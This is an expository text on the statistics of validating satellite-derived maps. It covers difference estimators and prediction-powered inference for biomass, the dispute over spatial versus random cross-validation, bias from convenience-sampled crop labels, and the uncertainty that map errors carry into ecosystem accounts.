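An accurate average for a country does not require an unbiased map. Suppose the forest consists of N pixels, with true biomass y and predicted biomass f in each. Then, exactly,

mean of y = mean of f + mean of (y − f).

Analysts know the first term on the right because they have a prediction for every pixel. The second term is the model's average error, and they can estimate it from field plots at n random locations. The difference estimator adds the two:

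estimate = mean of f over all pixels + mean of (y − f) over the sampled plots.

In a simple random sample, the average error at the plots is an unbiased estimate of the average error everywhere. Correcting the model's carbon estimate for this error gives an unbiased result however inaccurate the model is, as long as analysts keep the plots out of its training data. If some locations were more likely to be selected than others, analysts weight each error by the inverse of its location's probability of selection.

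Suppose a model's mean prediction for a forest is 150 t/ha of biomass, and measurements on 200 random plots average 12 t/ha above the predictions for those plots. The corrected estimate is 162 t/ha. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50 t/ha, the standard error is 50 ÷ √200, or 3.5 t/ha, and the 95% interval is 162 ± 7 t/ha. The uncorrected mean of 150 t/ha is well outside that interval. Across a million hectares, the 12 t/ha difference is 12 million tonnes of biomass, or about 22 million tonnes of CO₂.

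Plots alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but a noisier one. If biomass varies between plots with a standard deviation of 80 t/ha, 200 plots give a standard error of 5.7 t/ha. Matching the difference estimator would take

200 × (80 ÷ 50)² = 512 plots.

Using the map saves 312 field visits. Without it, the same precision would require 1 ÷ (1 − R²) times as many plots, where R² is about 0.61 for this model. With an R² of 0.9, the survey would need ten times as many plots without the map, and with an R² of 0.1 it would need only 11% more. A very poor model can make the estimate less precise than one from the plots alone, if the model's errors vary more than biomass does. Survey statisticians guard against this with the regression estimator, which first multiplies the predictions by a factor estimated from the sample.

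The method extends the one for land area. If y is 1 where forest was lost and 0 elsewhere, and f is 1 where the map shows loss and 0 elsewhere, the estimate in the earlier example is the 20,000 hectares mapped as loss, plus the 9,800 hectares of loss missing from the map, minus the 4,000 hectares wrongly mapped as loss. The total is 25,800 hectares, as before.

The correction applies to the average for the whole region and does not change the map. A government that wants a figure for one province can apply the same formula to the plots in that province, but 20 plots would give an interval of about ±22 t/ha. This makes it tempting to use the map for small areas, because its figures look precise, but the sample provides little information about their error.

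### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same correction from another direction. They often have millions of model predictions and a few hundred trusted labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a valid confidence interval from the two together. For a mean, PPI takes the average prediction over a large set of N unlabelled cases and adds the average error over n labelled ones. Its variance has two parts:

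variance = (variance of f) ÷ N + (variance of y − f) ÷ n.

If the analysts in the forest example ran the model on 10,000 random pixels instead of the whole country, the first part of the variance would be 0.4, because the predictions have a standard deviation of about 62 t/ha. The second part would be 12.5, and the interval would stay at about ±7 t/ha. If they ran the model on every pixel, they would know the average prediction exactly, so the first part would disappear and PPI for a mean would be the difference estimator.

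Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, traces the correction to survey work from 1976. PPI generalises the correction to quantities beyond means and totals. Its guarantee, like that of the survey method, depends mainly on the labelled cases being a random sample.

### Relationships computed from maps

Researchers also use maps to study relationships, such as whether protected areas slow deforestation or how forest cover changes with elevation. Errors in the map can distort the answer even if the map's total is right. For example, if a map shrinks high and low values towards the mean, a slope computed from it may be too flat.

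PPI corrects a slope much as it corrects a mean. Suppose a regression on the whole map gives a fall in forest cover of 6 percentage points for every 100 metres of elevation. At the sampled locations, the same regression gives a fall of 7 points with the map's values and 10 with the reference data. The map understates the fall by 3 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole region is a fall of 9 points.

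Lu and colleagues tested the method on a real case of this kind, with 67,968 mapped locations in the United States and 500 reference observations. The map alone understated how steeply forest cover falls with elevation, and its 95% interval did not contain the true value. The intervals from the 500 observations alone and from PPI both contained it, but the PPI interval was much narrower. Across their applications, which included deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon and American house prices, PPI was as precise as using up to 17 times as many reference observations alone. The gain shrinks when the map is poor.

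Earlier corrections relied on assumptions about the pattern of a map's errors. Lu and colleagues cite one method whose 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time in some simulations. PPI uses a random sample instead of those assumptions, so Lu and colleagues ask mapmakers to publish a random sample with every map.

Map errors also tend to be similar at nearby locations, so a model that underestimates carbon in one mountain forest will probably underestimate it in the next. According to Shirota's paper, if analysts know each location's chance of selection and weight the errors accordingly, the estimate is unbiased whatever the spatial pattern, because the locations were selected at random. The confidence interval still requires a sample large enough for the usual normal approximation.

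In the other case, some places were more likely than others to supply labels, and the correction does not use their true probabilities. Analysts may then fit a smooth geographical surface to the errors and use it to fill in the unsampled places. Any errors the surface misses can leave a fixed offset in the estimate. The standard error does not include this offset, because it measures how the estimate would vary between sets of labels. By Shirota's formula, an offset of one standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%, and an offset of two lowers it to about 48%.

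More labels do not necessarily help. With the 200 plots of the earlier example, an offset of 3.5 t/ha equals one standard error. With 800 plots collected in the same uneven way, the same offset would equal two standard errors, so the interval would be narrower and would miss the true value more often. A correction that gets the average right can also leave a slope wrong. In Shirota's test on European land survey points, a correction aimed at the slope substantially changed how often the intervals contained the true slope, although simpler methods remained competitive.

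### How current maps compare with forest inventories

Hunka and colleagues compared the GEDI and CCI maps with national forest inventories in Mexico, Peru, Laos and 30 regions and provinces of Spain. Averaged over all forest strata (the forest types or regions that each country estimates separately), GEDI was 0.4 t/ha above the inventories and CCI was 9.3 t/ha above, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both maps did well in the lowland Amazon forest of Peru, the densest and largest stratum in the comparison.

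The maps did less well in individual strata. At least one of the two fell within the inventory's 95% interval in 47 of 80 strata, whereas a map without error would do so in about 76. After allowing for sampling error, the steepness of the land accounted for 95% of the variation in GEDI's disagreements with the inventories and 73% of the variation in CCI's. Agreement is also easier with an inventory that has few plots, such as Peru's with 358, because its intervals are wide. CCI's agreement is weaker evidence than GEDI's because its team had used published inventory figures for calibration.

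Where the researchers had no inventory, they could only compare the two maps with each other. The maps differed by more than 50 t/ha in about 13% of the ecological regions that GEDI covers. In the moist forests of the Congo basin, the CCI estimate fell within GEDI's 95% interval in only about 20% of the one-kilometre cells. At least one map must be far off there, and the region has too few field plots to determine which.

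The dense forest inventory in the United States allows finer tests. *Validating remotely sensed biomass estimates with forest inventory data* (Cao, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) compares a commercial map from terraPulse with inventory estimates in Utah, Nevada and Washington. Two of the six authors work for the company. Across 959 hexagons of 64,000 hectares each, the map had an R² of 0.88 and a typical error of 27 t/ha. The regression slope of 0.99 suggests almost no shrinkage, but the map was still too low in the dense forests of western Washington, probably because its optical inputs saturate. An R² of 0.88 is also easier to reach across three states that range from desert to rainforest, because any map that distinguishes the two will have a high R².

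Hudak and colleagues tested ten maps in Oregon at scales from counties down to single plots. Maps built mainly on images from the Landsat satellites agreed best with the ground data for counties and hexagons. Maps built on airborne lidar did best for plots and for forest stands, which averaged 18 hectares. Maps that relied mostly on radar agreed less well, in a region where much of the forest is far above the saturation point. The advantage of the Landsat maps may be partly an artefact, because several of the maps were trained on the same inventory plots used to test them. Hudak and colleagues report that their ground data were fully independent of the maps only at the stand scale.

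Newer AI has made little difference so far. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) compared a recent version of the CCI map with a model that starts from the output of a foundation model, a large neural network already trained on satellite data. The two were nearly equal in accuracy against reference values averaged over 10-kilometre cells. The new model was 1.2 t/ha too low on average and CCI 0.6 t/ha too low. Where training data were nearby, both were 4 to 5 t/ha too high. Small average biases like these can hide large ones of opposite sign, and averaging over 10 kilometres also removes local errors that would matter to the owner of a single forest.

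Changes over time are harder to map than stocks. *Consistency analysis of interannual variations of multi-source forest biomass data* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked yearly changes in the CCI maps against ground measurements. The correlation was 0.36 where biomass had grown and below 0.15 where it had fallen, and the maps understated both gains and losses. Payments for reducing emissions depend on the losses, which the maps capture less well.

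The uncertainty reported with a map can also mislead. If each pixel's error were independent, a typical error of 50 t/ha would shrink to 0.05 t/ha in the average of a million one-hectare pixels. *A comprehensive framework for assessing the accuracy and uncertainty* reports that errors in four global maps were correlated over distances of 50 to 104 kilometres. A million hectares is a square 100 kilometres across. In the extreme case where all the pixels in each 50-kilometre quarter of that square shared a single error, the average would rest on only four independent errors, and its standard error would be 25 t/ha. The true standard error lies between these two figures, but much closer to 25 t/ha than a calculation from pixel errors alone would suggest. Where a scheme reduces its payments to account for uncertainty, the difference also changes the amount paid.

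### Thirty years of methods

Papucci and colleagues reviewed 80 influential studies from 1992 to 2022 that mapped or estimated biomass over at least 1,000 hectares. They scored each from 0 to 5 on the quality of its satellite data, field data, statistics, quality control and other elements. The average score trended up from 2.5 to 3.3 over the period. Statistical procedures (1.8 to 3.4) and the transparency of the methods (2.0 to 3.6) improved most, while quality control hardly improved.

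Of the studies, 32.5% had placed their field plots for convenience or to suit a particular purpose, and 23.8% did not make clear how they had chosen them. More than half therefore could not show that they had the random sample that the difference estimator requires. Only about 10% had shared any data or code. The review also found widespread statistical confusion, with many authors building their estimates on model-based assumptions, judging them as if the forest were fixed, and then reporting the resulting trend from over- to underestimation as a surprise.

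The first author did most of the scoring, and one criterion was whether a study had dealt with shrinkage towards the mean, the focus of Ståhl's own work. Ståhl is an author of the review, the 2024 paper and the regression tests, so these are not three independent judgments. But the proportion of studies without a clear sampling design does not depend on his view of shrinkage. The review also leaves out most work with GEDI, which mainly appeared after 2022.

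In *Still huge errors in remote sensing assessments of global forests*, a 2026 news release from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, Ståhl said that national estimates from satellites and models can be wrong by several tens of percent. This is compatible with Hunka and colleagues' finding of no systematic deviation in four countries, because the average difference across 80 strata can be small even when the errors in many of them are large. Ståhl recommends combining remote sensing with field data, as Sweden does with airborne laser scanning and field plots.

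### Why there is no single map

Countries that want to use a biomass map have to choose between several that disagree. To solve this, the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), which coordinates the world's space agencies, opened an action with the American, European and Japanese agencies (CEOS, 2022). They aimed to produce one harmonised product with estimates for every jurisdiction. According to a May 2022 presentation, CEOS would endorse the product in support of the Paris Agreement's global stocktake, the five-yearly review of collective progress.

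Hunka and colleagues' comparison of the GEDI and CCI maps shows a technical obstacle to merging them. The usual method gives more weight to the more precise estimate, which works only if both standard errors cover the same sources of uncertainty. GEDI's standard error covers both the sampling of its tracks and the uncertainty in its models, but CCI's omits the uncertainty in the inventory figures used to calibrate it. Suppose one map gives 200 t/ha with a standard error of 10, and the other gives 150 with a standard error of 5. The weighted average is 160, but if the second map's true standard error were 20, the average should be 190. Hunka and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet say whether the two maps could be fused.

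CEOS gives a more practical reason for ending the work. By 2023–2024 the participants agreed that harmonising maps for no specified use was inefficient, since countries needed different things from them. The successor action, CEOS's *Alignment of space-based biomass products with user needs in a consistent manner* (2026), calls the single product "not feasible". It aims to help countries combine the existing maps with their own inventories for their climate reports. It is due to finish at the end of 2028.

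The new aim fits the statistics better, because a country with a random sample of plots can use any of the maps in the difference estimator. The choice of map affects the width of its interval but not whether the estimate is biased. The country can try several maps and see which leaves the smallest errors, ideally on a separate set of plots. Few countries had started using biomass maps by 2023. Hunka and colleagues cite a review of 75 national submissions in which about 5% of countries used them. Those maps were all a decade old, and none was used as a direct source of estimates.

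The plots are harder to obtain. Hudak and colleagues cite a survey of 236 countries and territories in which 150 had a national forest inventory and 41 updated a complete one every five to ten years. In the rest, a map may be the only recent evidence, and the government has little or nothing to correct it with.

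## Testing a model against reference data

A country without field plots often has to judge a map by the accuracy score its makers published. That score usually comes from the same labelled dataset used to build the model. The mapmakers set aside some of the labelled locations, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the labels they held back. Cross-validation repeats this until every location has been used for testing once. In the ten-fold version, the mapmakers split the locations into ten groups, or folds, and fit the model ten times, leaving out a different fold each time.

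According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026), most mapping studies in ecology and the geosciences choose their model by cross-validation alone, and many also use it to judge the finished map. Using the same folds for both inflates the score, because if a team tries fifty versions of a model and publishes the best version's score, part of that version's lead is due to luck.

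### What a score measures

For quantities such as biomass, mapmakers usually report R² and the typical error. For classes such as crops, they often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false positives + missed cases).

A perfect map scores 1. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

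The score depends heavily on where the test points are. In the earlier forest-loss example, the error matrix in hectares gives an F1 of 0.70 for loss and 0.99 for everything else, so macro-F1 is 0.85. For the same map and the same 500 points, the raw counts give 0.87 and 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.92. The scores differ only because the points are weighted differently.

*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) treats map accuracy as a fixed property of a map and an area, namely how well the map matches the truth across all the locations where people will use it. Held-back labels can replace an independent probability sample only if they represent the whole area.

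### Test points next to training points

Places close together tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. If field plots are clustered and analysts pick the test plots at random, nearly every test plot has a training plot close by. The model can then score well by reproducing the values of nearby training plots.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, compared two ways of testing a model of forest biomass. Their data came from more than 190,000 forest inventory plots in five central African countries, containing 11.8 million trees. They averaged the plots into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares and trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, on nine satellite variables and 27 climate and terrain variables. Random ten-fold cross-validation gave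 an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare (t/ha). When they grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters and left out whole clusters at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 t/ha, hardly better than the 82 t/ha they got by predicting the average biomass everywhere.

The team also tested the model on one square at a time, after removing all training squares within a chosen radius. R² was about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. Biomass itself was correlated over distances of up to about 120 kilometres. A second model that used only geographical coordinates predicted biomass about as well as the first. The satellite and climate variables were enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. In effect, the first model used them to identify a square's location and predicted roughly the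 biomass of nearby plots.

Analysts often check whether a model's errors are spatially correlated, but that check would have missed the problem in this test because the errors showed no such correlation under random cross-validation. Comparing a random split with a spatial one reveals the problem, as does plotting the score against distance from the training data.

The usual fix is spatial cross-validation, in which analysts assign whole blocks of land to folds, sometimes with an empty buffer between them. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* advises making blocks much larger than the distance over which the model's errors are correlated. With smaller blocks, test points near the edges are close to training points in the next block. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) concludes that estimates of model performance are most accurate when training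 and test data are far enough apart that no spatial dependence remains between them.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argued that this repair also gives a wrong answer. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth so they could calculate the real error of any model trained on samples from it. They drew 500 training points in each of three layouts (a regular grid, a simple random sample and a clustered sample), tested the model in several ways, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

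Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random sample but overestimated accuracy for the clustered sample. The two spatial methods underestimated accuracy in every layout. Only a separate random sample of 500 test points gave unbiased estimates in every layout.

A small example shows why both kinds of split can fail. Suppose a map's typical error is 40 t/ha within 20 kilometres of a field plot and 80 t/ha everywhere else, and the plots are in tight clusters. A random split tests the model almost entirely near training plots and reports about 40. A spatial split tests it only far from them and reports about 80. The true figure depends on how much of the country is near a plot:

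| Share of land within 20 km of a plot | Random split reports | Spatial split reports | True typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 80 | √(0.90 × 40² + 0.10 × 80²) = 46 |
| 25% | 40 | 80 | √(0.25 × 40² + 0.75 × 80²) = 72 |

A random sample of the whole country would include places near the training plots and places far from them in the right proportions. Some sample points would fall beside training plots, which is legitimate because some of the map's pixels do too.

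The two groups also define independence differently. Ploton and colleagues want test values that neighbouring training plots do not help to predict. Wadoux and colleagues count two points as independent if the sampling procedure selected them separately, however alike the places are. Independence in this second sense is enough to estimate a finished map's accuracy over its own area. Someone who wants to apply the model in a region with no training data needs a test on distant places. Wadoux and colleagues reply that Ploton's team was judging a map, and that nobody has clearly defined what it would mean to validate a mapping model separately from its map.

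They do agree that random splits overstate the accuracy of maps made from clustered data, and most large collections of field data are clustered. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite two maps whose R² fell when researchers switched to a spatial split, from 0.46 to 0.19 for a global map of soil nematodes and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a map of leaf traits. By the reasoning above, the real accuracy of such maps probably lies between the random-split and spatial-split figures.

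Later methods try to find that middle point when nobody has a random sample. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) kept the random split but gave test points more weight where points were sparse. They tested this on biomass and soil carbon in western Europe with five layouts of points, from a regular grid to a copy of Ploton's African layout with its large gaps. Weighting reduced the bias in every layout except the most clustered, where the model had to extrapolate over much of the map. There, blocked cross-validation came closest to the truth but was still biased. The paper, which Heuvelink and Wadoux co-wrote, narrows their earlier claim that spatial splits do worse than random ones even on clustered data.

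Linnenbrink and colleagues favour choosing folds so that the distances between test and training points match the distances between the map's pixels and the training points. If a quarter of the country is within 20 kilometres of a plot, about a quarter of the test points should be too. They repeated the Amazon experiment with additional layouts, and this method gave reliable estimates in all of them except one, where the model predicted an entirely new region. There, even the matched folds gave estimates that were too optimistic, because none of the existing points had that region's conditions. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop the fold-matching method they tested, but de Bruin's team reached a similar conclusion about extrapolation.

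For such regions they recommend publishing an "area of applicability", the part of the map where the satellite and climate variables resemble those in the training data. The accuracy score applies only inside it. The area also reveals inflated scores. The threshold for resemblance comes from the cross-validation, so a random split of clustered data gives a high score but a small area of applicability.

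Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate of map accuracy. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the best substitute when no such sample exists, and a government that publishes a national total can avoid needing a substitute by paying for a probability sample.

### Labels collected where access is easy

Labelled places can also differ from the rest of a country in ways other than distance, because survey teams drive along roads, skip tiny fields and avoid steep hills. Spatial splits do little about this, since every fold still consists of places the teams chose to visit. If nobody labelled tiny fields, no split of the labels can test the model on them.

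In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Microsoft researchers Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They needed places where they knew the correct crop for every field, so they used the European Union's crop registers, which record what farmers declare when they apply for subsidies. The study covered five regions: Goriška in Slovenia, Osnabrück in Germany, and Hérault, Vaucluse and Bouches-du-Rhône in France. In each region, a model had to distinguish the most common crop from all the others. The most common crop was silage maize in Osnabrück and vineyards in the other four regions.

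The team simulated six practices from the survey literature: labelling fields near roads, near settlements, at low elevation, on gentle slopes, in a single pilot area, or above a certain size. Each campaign drew 1,000 fields using one of these practices. They trained the model, scored it by random five-fold cross-validation, and compared that score with the model's true macro-F1 on 5,000 fields drawn at random from the region.

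Drawing the labels evenly gave a score that was right to within 0.01. Favouring large fields in Goriška made it 0.20 too high, and labelling a single pilot area in Vaucluse made it 0.17 too high. Biases towards roads and settlements, which people probably worry about most, changed the score by at most 0.02. In Osnabrück no practice inflated the score by more than about 0.03. So a biased sample inflates the score only if the model does worse on the fields the sample leaves out.

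To correct the score, the team used a weighted form of prediction-powered inference (PPI). They first trained a second model to estimate the probability q that a field came from the labelled set rather than the randomly chosen one, then gave each labelled field a weight of (1 − q) ÷ q. A field typical of the labelled set, with q = 0.8, gets a weight of 0.25, while a field of a kind the campaign rarely visited, with q = 0.1, gets a weight of 9. The corrected score starts from the crop model's predictions on the random fields and adjusts them by the weighted errors on the labelled fields.

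The table gives each method's average error under the practice that inflated the score most in each region. Positive numbers mean the method overstated macro-F1.

| Region | Practice | Random cross-validation | Blocks of 5 km | Weighted PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška | Large fields | +0.192 | +0.181 | +0.065 |
| Vaucluse | Pilot area | +0.170 | +0.166 | +0.065 |
| Hérault | Large fields | +0.119 | +0.115 | +0.002 |
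| Bouches-du-Rhône | Pilot area | +0.111 | +0.031 | +0.048 |
| Osnabrück | Large fields | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.001 |

The worst error was 0.18 with blocks and 0.07 with weighted PPI. Fold matching did little better than blocks in the three regions with the largest gaps. Most of weighted PPI's improvement came from the weights, since reweighting the cross-validation errors without PPI's extra term did almost as well.

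The average error makes the correction look better than it is, because a single campaign can be well off in either direction. Across all the regions and practices, the typical error of one run fell only from 0.057 to 0.040, and the method's 95% intervals contained the true score 89% of the time. Zaytar and colleagues also chose regions and rule strengths that were likely to produce large gaps. Real gaps in these places are probably smaller, although a real campaign may combine several of these practices.

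They then applied the method to three sets of labels from Kenya, where no register exists. The estimate changed most for Helmets, which has 2,478 labels from cameras worn by people travelling along roads. Each photograph gives a crop label for the field it shows and a non-crop label for the camera's position, so every non-crop label is on a road. Random cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93 for separating crops from other land. This fell to 0.76 with blocks and 0.61 with weighted PPI. The estimates for the other two sets rose by 0.02 and 0.07, and their intervals include no change.

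The 0.61 rests on very few labels. Trees and shrubs cover 63% of the region but account for only 14% of the labels, so the few labels that resemble them carry enormous weight. Half of the total weight falls on 8 labels. A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

If 990 labels have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only about 14. For Helmets, the effective size was 20, and the 95% interval for the score ran from 0.34 to 0.82. This is poor evidence that the true score is near 0.61, but good evidence that 0.93 is too high, since the interval ends well below 0.93 and the estimate fell in all 30 repeated runs.

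Any agency can use the second model to test its own labels. If the model can easily distinguish the labelled places from random ones, the labels do not represent the region. Adding labels in the neglected places is better than giving old labels more weight, because weighting cannot recover conditions that nobody labelled. For Helmets this need not be expensive, because people can usually recognise forest in a satellite photograph without going there.

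### Satellite foundation models outside their training regions

Foundation models are supposed to reduce the need for labels. The crop models in the Microsoft study used AlphaEarth, a Google model that condenses a year of satellite data for each ten-metre pixel into 64 numbers, called an embedding. Analysts can train a small model on these numbers with few labels. The embeddings are meant to capture general features of land, so that a model trained in one place will work in another.

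The pilot-area rule tests this hope, because nearly all the labels came from one part of a region and the map covered the rest. Cross-validation overstated macro-F1 by 0.17 in Vaucluse, 0.12 in Bouches-du-Rhône, 0.05 in Goriška, 0.04 in Hérault and 0.01 in Osnabrück. So even with embeddings, labels from one area did not reliably show how accurate the model would be in the next, even within a single French department. The study did not compare AlphaEarth with older kinds of satellite data, so AlphaEarth embeddings may still transfer better than those do. Moving a model to another country or continent would probably be harder.

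*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* treats as an open question when adapting a foundation model beats training one from scratch, and notes that the field lacks standard tests across diverse regions. It also points out that published embeddings are themselves map products, with input errors and seams between tiles. A country that uses them inherits those errors and needs its own test sample, as it would with any other model.

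Embeddings were more clearly useful for finding bias in the labels. When Zaytar and colleagues calculated the weights from embeddings, the typical error of a single run was 0.040. It was 0.061 when they used the variable that had caused the bias, such as field size, because this put the weight on fewer labels.

### Interpreters who disagree

Even with a perfect random sample, the reference data depend on the people who interpret the images at each point. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* cites 2004 work by Powell and colleagues on maps of the Brazilian Amazon, where interpreters disagreed 30% of the time or more, and the rate varied widely between classes.

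Suppose interpreters label points as forest or not forest, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If two interpreters disagree on 30% of points, p, the chance that each labels a point correctly, is about 0.82. A flawless map would then match only about 82% of one interpreter's labels. A majority vote among three such interpreters would be right about 91% of the time, so extra readings reduce the problem but do not remove it.

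Mistakes in the reference data make a map look less accurate than it is if they are unrelated to the map's own mistakes, and more accurate if the map shares them. If the model learned from one interpreter's labels and the same person labels the test points, both may call young plantations forest, and the error matrix will show agreement. Comparing interpreters will not reveal a mistake they all make, for example because they are all looking at the same blurred image. Finding it requires checking some points against better evidence, usually in the field. The Copenhagen trial shows how far image readings can differ from a ground survey.

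An agency detects ordinary disagreement between interpreters by having at least two people label the same points separately, and it publishes how often they differ on each class. The recommended fixes are to use interpreters who did not make the map, hide its labels from them, and settle differences by consensus. The map and the reference labels can also appear to disagree because of location or timing. A point may be a few metres off, so analysts sometimes compare its label with the most common class in the surrounding three-by-three block of map pixels. If the reference images are from a different year than the map, a real clearing can look like a map error.

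### A validation protocol

Put in order, the advice in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* amounts to a protocol that a statistical office could follow:

1. Decide what the map is for and define its classes before making it. The interpreters must use the same definition of forest as the map.
2. Draw a probability sample of test locations from the whole mapped area, and keep them out of training and model selection.
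3. Set the number of points by the precision that users need, with a minimum for each class.
4. Fix the labelling rules: the size of the patch that each label describes, the images or field visits to use, and what counts as agreement with the map.
5. Have several independent interpreters label the points without seeing the map, using images from the same period.
6. Calculate the error matrix in units of ground area. On a latitude and longitude grid, a pixel at 60° north covers half as much ground as one at the equator, so counting pixels gives the wrong weights.
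7. Publish the accuracy of each class with its interval, the sampling method, and where licences allow, the points themselves with the map's values.
8. Repeat the assessment when the map changes. One proposed standard for regularly updated maps is that false positives and missed areas should each stay below 15%, with similar accuracy from year to year.

Steps 7 and 8 are in tension because mapmakers can train the next version on a published sample. Each update therefore needs some new points that they have not seen.

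The guidelines use two real products as examples of these choices. WorldCereal, a global system that maps cropland and crop types, split its training data at random into 70% for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for testing, without accounting for location. Ploton and colleagues' argument implies that its test score could be badly inflated. But before making the maps, the team had drawn 50,000 sites at random across the world, and several experts later interpreted each one from detailed images and satellite records. The published cropland accuracies come from those sites, so the split does not affect them. Crop types are hard to recognise from above, so the team checked them against whatever street-level photographs were available and reported the result as agreement, not accuracy. Van Tricht, the first author of the WorldCereal paper, is also one of the guidelines' many authors, but the guidelines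 acknowledge the weakness of the split.

The other product is ECHOSAT, a global map of tree canopy height. Its makers separated training data from test data more carefully. They reserved a test square 960 metres wide in each satellite image tile and kept training patches at least 360 metres from test patches. But 360 metres is still a short distance if canopy height varies as gradually as biomass does in central Africa. The training and test data also came from the same space laser, GEDI, so an error in its heights would appear in both. The test excludes forests north of GEDI's range, including all of Scandinavia's. The team compared the map with airborne laser data in only one French forest, and it acknowledges that independent validation remains to be done.

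The difference arises partly because people can recognise a crop field in a photograph but cannot read a tree's height from one. A probability sample for canopy height would need laser flights or field crews at randomly chosen places, which would cost much more per point.

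## Ecosystem accounts and monetary values

An ecosystem account needs maps that sort land into classes and models that predict quantities such as carbon. Some accounts also include monetary values. *Accounting for Nature*, by Randen, Lindseth and Peltola, describes the five linked accounts that make up SEEA Ecosystem Accounting. The extent account records the area of each ecosystem type at the start and end of a period. The condition account records indicators of quality, such as the amount of dead wood in a forest. The services account records what people get from ecosystems in physical units, such as tonnes of carbon or overnight stays by tourists. The other two accounts record the monetary value of each year's services and of the ecosystems as assets that will supply services in future.

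According to the United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* (2024), the physical accounts are an international statistical standard, while monetary valuation has only agreed principles and recommendations. When the UN Statistical Commission adopted the framework, it recognised that concerns about the valuation methods were still unresolved.

### From a forest to a sum of money

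Carbon retention is the service a forest provides by keeping carbon out of the air. To get a yearly value, compilers can treat the stored carbon like a rented asset and charge a small percentage of the price of a tonne for each year of storage. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column gives one standard error as a share of the value.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | Relative error |
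|---|---|---|---|
| Forest area | 1,000,000 ha | A model predicts it from images, and a random sample can check it | 15% |
| Carbon stored, as CO₂ | 440 t per ha | Crews measure it on plots, and a model predicts it elsewhere | 20% |
| Yearly charge | 3% of the price | Compilers assume it | 30% |
| Price | $50 per t of CO₂ | Compilers choose it from a market, a policy or an economic model | 40% |

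Multiplying the four factors gives $660 million a year. Satellites and field crews contribute only to the first two.

The United Kingdom's accounts show how sensitive such a figure can be to measurement error. The Office for National Statistics valued the greenhouse gas service of UK habitats at minus £330 million in 2023, because the habitats emitted about 1 million tonnes more CO₂ equivalent than they absorbed. Forestry absorbed a net 18 million tonnes, while peatland, much of it degraded, emitted 15 million. If the peatland figure were 10% too high, the habitats would actually have absorbed a net half a million tonnes or so, and the service would have a positive value.

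### Extent accounts for Oslo, checked against a sample

Errors in the extent account pass into every later account. Venter, Czúcz and colleagues (2024), in *'Uncertainty audit' for ecosystem accounting*, measured these errors for the municipality of Oslo. They used two satellite maps, one they made from Sentinel-2 images and one from Google's Dynamic World, a global land cover product. For each map, they drew a stratified probability sample of locations, classified them by eye from aerial photographs, and calculated areas with the stratified estimator.

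Venter and Barton, in *Quantifying and reporting uncertainty in biophysical ecosystem service accounts*, give the Dynamic World results in hectares. The table shows the net change in each class, with 95% intervals for the sample.

| | 2015–2018 map | 2015–2018 sample | 2018–2021 map | 2018–2021 sample | 2015–2021 map | 2015–2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | +132 | −15 ± 94 | +60 | −36 ± 78 | +193 | −160 ± 146 |
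| Bare or built-up | +868 | +234 ± 166 | −276 | −16 ± 120 | +592 | +282 ± 212 |
| Tall vegetation | −1,137 | −281 ± 186 | +165 | −34 ± 138 | −972 | −223 ± 217 |
| Short vegetation | +137 | +62 ± 163 | +51 | +86 ± 124 | +188 | +101 ± 198 |

Over the six years, the pixel count overstated the loss of tall vegetation more than fourfold. It also showed bare and built-up land shrinking by 276 hectares between 2018 and 2021, but the sample showed no detectable change. Nine of the map's twelve changes and all of its opening and closing areas fall outside the sample's intervals. For 2015, the map showed 903 hectares of short vegetation, compared with a sample estimate of 5,006.

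On average, the bias was 195% of the true change for land that moved from one class to another, and 15% for land that stayed in its class. The 195% is rough because the "true" changes are sample estimates, many of them close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce a huge percentage. For tall vegetation in 2018–2021, for example, the map and the sample differ by 199 hectares, almost six times the estimated change of 34 hectares. Slides that Venter and Barton presented on the same work give an average of 150%. By either figure, the average error was larger than the change.

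The sample also had limited power, with statistically significant changes in only five of the twelve cases and none in 2018–2021. The average bias was lower for the six-year period (81%) than for three-year periods (99%), because more land changes in six years while the errors stay about the same size. The team's locally trained map had an overall accuracy of 81%, against 75% for Dynamic World.

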